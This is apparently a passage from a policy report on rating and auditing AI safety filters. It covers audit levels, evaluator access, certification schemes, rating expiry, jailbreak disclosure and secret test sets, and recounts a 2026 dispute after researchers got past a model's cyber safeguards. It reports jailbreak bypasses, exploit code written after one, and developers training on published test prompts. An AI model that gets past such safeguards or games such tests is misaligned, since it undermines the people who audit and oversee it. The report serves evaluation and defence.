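| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, safety records and staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
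| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with checks on the hardware to detect deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are guesses, and the later dates assumed that heavy investment would begin soon.

An AAL-1 audit covers much of what a filter rating requires. The auditors run their own private tests, can switch the safety classifiers on and off, and do limited red-teaming. But they accept most of the company's statements without checking them, and they do not verify that the system they tested is the one the company has deployed, as auditors do from AAL-2 up. A rating based on an AAL-1 audit would therefore have the same gap as the approval of the ET-Plus guardrail terminal.

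Brundage and colleagues would prefer to audit whole companies, because a favourable finding about one product can mislead people about the others. A developer may also run preview versions for partners or internal tools with looser filters. A filter rating is just as narrow, which is another reason it should name the deployment it covers.

### Who pays the auditor

Philanthropists and the AI companies provide most of the money for outside assessments. A developer that pays its auditor can influence the result even if the fee is fixed, because it also chooses who gets the next contract. Auditing rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to the auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An auditor of AI developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and there are barely that many leading developers.

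Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators and an industry-wide levy as other possible sources of funding, but don't recommend one. At AAL-3, they would no longer let the audited company pay. They also want a body that inspects the auditors' work and can revoke their accreditation. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would gain from a larger auditing industry, but these proposals would constrain those organisations too.

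### What evaluators get to see

Independent testers need time and access as well as money, since a tester with only a week and a chat window can't find much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) defines three levels of access for evaluators. These levels are separate from the attacker's access level in a threat envelope, because an evaluator may need to look inside a classifier to judge how well it would stop an attacker who can only type prompts.

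At the lowest level of access, evaluators can query the model, read its written reasoning and switch the classifiers on and off. At the middle level, they can also fine-tune the model and see how the classifiers respond to each prompt. At the highest level, they can inspect the model's internals and test the classifiers separately from the model.

Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues include that minimum in all three of their levels of access. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, too little for even the lowest level. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried the highest level on a closed model. Access to filters has sometimes been better. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers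 details of their safeguards' design, known weaknesses and classifier scores.

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks from outside evaluation, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends. The report, which Google supported, draws on 39 experts. It recommends giving evaluators only what they need, for a limited time, under access tiers shared across the industry.

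More access isn't always better for testing a filter. A red team needs generous query limits, but a team testing account bans has to look like an ordinary customer, because a developer that recognises the testers may treat them differently. This kind of test would break the developer's terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for researchers who run such tests in good faith.

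### Certificates already on sale

Companies can already buy certification for AI products, but not a rating against a stated attacker. The best-developed scheme is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). Its security requirements include adversarial testing and safeguards against jailbreaks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. An accounting firm such as Sensiba audits the agent and writes a report, and AIUC issues the certificate. The British standards body BSI also offers certification, which its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes as combining adversarial testing with a structured audit.

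The company that wants the certificate pays for it, much as bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also sells insurance, so it would lose money if it certified unsafe agents it had insured. This gives it an incentive to be strict, but the incentive is weaker for harms the policy doesn't cover, such as a stranger using the agent's answers to make a weapon.

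NSS Labs, a security-testing company, published a framework in March 2026 for testing guardrails while a system is running. It covers hostile inputs, data leaking through outputs, and AI agents. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the work. All three sell security or cloud services, so they have an interest in what such tests include. The framework advises buyers to ask who tested a control and under what conditions. These are the right questions, but customers would still need the answers in a form they can compare.

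### What ends a rating

An AI filter's rating can become outdated in an afternoon, much faster than a road barrier's.

| Event | Example | What the issuer would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | GPT-6.2 Astra became less resistant to jailbreaks during development | Repeat all the tests |
| Retuned classifier | Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August | Repeat the attacks and the harmless requests in that domain |
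| Newly published attack | Someone posts a universal jailbreak online | Try the attack and correct the affected cells |
| Cheaper attack tools | A better search program appears, or the developer cuts its prices | Rerun the automated search and recalculate the cost |
| Change in who has access | Anthropic expanded its programmes for vetted users with Fable 5.2 | Check whether the stated attacker can now reach a looser version |

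A developer knows in advance when it will release a model, retune a classifier or admit new users, so the issuer can require it to give notice. New attacks and cheaper tools usually come from outside the developer, so the issuer would have to look for them.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The clearest example of a dispute over whether a filter was still good enough began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Within days, Amazon researchers reported that they had got past its cyber safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

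The order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, after the 90-minute deadline had passed. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, described the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report as minor and already known. It didn't mention that the model had also written exploit code. A later Anthropic post mentioned the exploit code and listed eight other models that could write the same code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

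Officials maintained that the bypass had unlocked dangerous capabilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials before the shutdown. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and of dismissing the problem as isolated.

Anthropic had meanwhile shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who judged that the researchers had asked only for ordinary defensive work. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed a letter urging the government to lift the controls. Moussouris's review may have made matters worse, since Axios quoted an official as saying the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". An expert hired by one side during a dispute is unlikely to persuade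 the other, even if the analysis is good.

Anthropic then worked with the government on the stricter classifier. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would only weaken the model for defenders, and she was partly right, because over-refusal rose. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its safeguards as well as its models.

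An issuer accepted by both sides could have rated the cyber filter at launch. The rating might have recorded that skilled teams found no universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours, and that giving help also available from weaker models didn't count as a failure. The issuer could then have repeated Anthropic's comparison with other models. If it had got the same result, Amazon's finding would not have contradicted the rating, and everyone could have known this within days.

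The rating wouldn't have settled whether officials should accept the remaining risk. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no rating can guarantee. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials also distrusted Anthropic because it had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links to China.

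The Commerce Department, which issued the order, has its own AI testing centre, CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the main disagreement was about how much risk to accept from a strong filter, and more testing would not have resolved it.

### Expiry dates, retests and bounties

A fixed expiry date is the simplest way to keep ratings current. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months to stay valid, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. For a filter, even three months can be too long. A 20-business-day evaluation that began when Fable 5 returned on July 1 would have finished at the end of July. Anthropic changed the biology filter on August 7, so the biology result would have been out of date about ten days after testing ended.

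Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety configuration, and is downgraded automatically when one of them changes materially. There is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to trigger a downgrade. If every small update required a new audit, a developer that makes five updates a year would spend at least $1.5 million a year on audits, even at AAL-1.

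Replaying old attacks would be much cheaper. FAR.AI's random search on Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700, so an issuer could afford to repeat a similar search after every update. This would probably catch a regression like GPT-6.2 Astra's, but it wouldn't show how the new version handles new attacks. A skilled team could try new attacks every few months.

The issuer would also have to detect unannounced changes. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to weaker models when their servers are overloaded, without telling evaluators. Some tools can recognise a model from patterns in its answers, but a retuned classifier might leave those patterns unchanged. The issuer should therefore also send borderline requests regularly and record which ones the filter blocks.

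A permanent bounty, which pays anyone who finds a jailbreak, can provide evidence between tests. A successful claim is a good reason to review the rating. An unclaimed bounty is only weak evidence that the filter is strong, because nobody knows how many people tried or whether someone found a jailbreak and sold it for more.

When a result no longer holds, the issuer should withdraw it publicly, since customers may be relying on it. If the vulnerability hasn't been fixed, the issuer could first mark the affected cell "under review" for a few weeks, without describing the attack, while the developer works on a fix. With Fable 5, this would have been a middle course between doing nothing and shutting off the model for everyone, though officials who saw an urgent threat might have rejected it.

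### Where a jailbreak report goes

An issuer can act only on jailbreaks it hears about. FAR.AI's tests in June and July found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. By August 3, someone had found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Many jailbreaks, unlike that one, don't become public.

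Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and researchers must be accepted to take part. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's forbids them to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. The developers grade the reports themselves, using criteria that the researchers can't see.

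Since the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic has had a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Developers may stay silent partly because they fear that a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them later.

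Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

- Limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can tell governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year, on all the major types of harm.
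- Share data on jailbreaks and fixes with other developers regularly.

Later, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade the reports. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then allow a limited period for fixes before the researcher could publish. It would also pay bounties from a fund the developers provide, and publish how often jailbreaks occur in each model, how severe they are and how long fixes take. The clearinghouse would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

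Google objects that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" instead of a disclosure programme. This is partly right, since a jailbreak is usually harder to remove completely than an ordinary software bug. But Anthropic blocked nearly all uses of Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, which suggests that a deadline of a few months is reasonable for many narrow jailbreaks. The clearinghouse would need excellent security because it would hold working attacks on several companies' models.

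Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might gain work from such reforms, but the case for them doesn't depend on whether it does. Under the current agreements, a developer could display a good rating for months while a researcher who had broken the filter was legally forbidden to tell the issuer. An issuer could prevent this by requiring the developer to pass on every serious report as a condition of the rating.

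### Open and secret tests

If an issuer publishes its attack prompts, anyone can check the result, but the developer can train the filter on them. Such training does some good, because the filter learns to block those attacks, but its score on them is then weak evidence of how it would handle others. Secret prompts test that better, though customers have to trust that the issuer chose hard prompts and graded the answers fairly. In biology, the issuer may have to keep the prompts and answer keys secret, because they can contain dangerous information.

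The prompts are also difficult to keep secret, because the issuer has to send them to the developer's servers to test a hosted model. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test data without the auditor's consent, but report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on it. Auditors can add distinctive marker text to the prompts, which may later reveal that a model was trained on them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried sealed hardware that protects both the model and the test, but only with small systems that weren't in public use.

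For some filters, a promise not to keep testers' prompts would conflict with the safeguards. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. To exempt testers, it would have to know which accounts were theirs, and that would spoil a test of account bans. Testers might therefore have to run some secret prompts on ordinary accounts and treat those prompts as public afterwards.

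A partly published test seems better than a fully open or fully secret one. Suppose an issuer writes 1,000 attack prompts of similar difficulty and publishes a random half. If the filter later blocks 98% of the published prompts but only 80% of the secret ones, the gap is far too large to be chance, and the developer has probably trained on the published half. The rating should then use the 80%. The issuer could publish its grading rules and pass marks before the test, so that it couldn't change them to suit the result. After each round, it could release the used prompts that are safe to publish and write new ones, so that outsiders could check its past work without developers seeing the next test.
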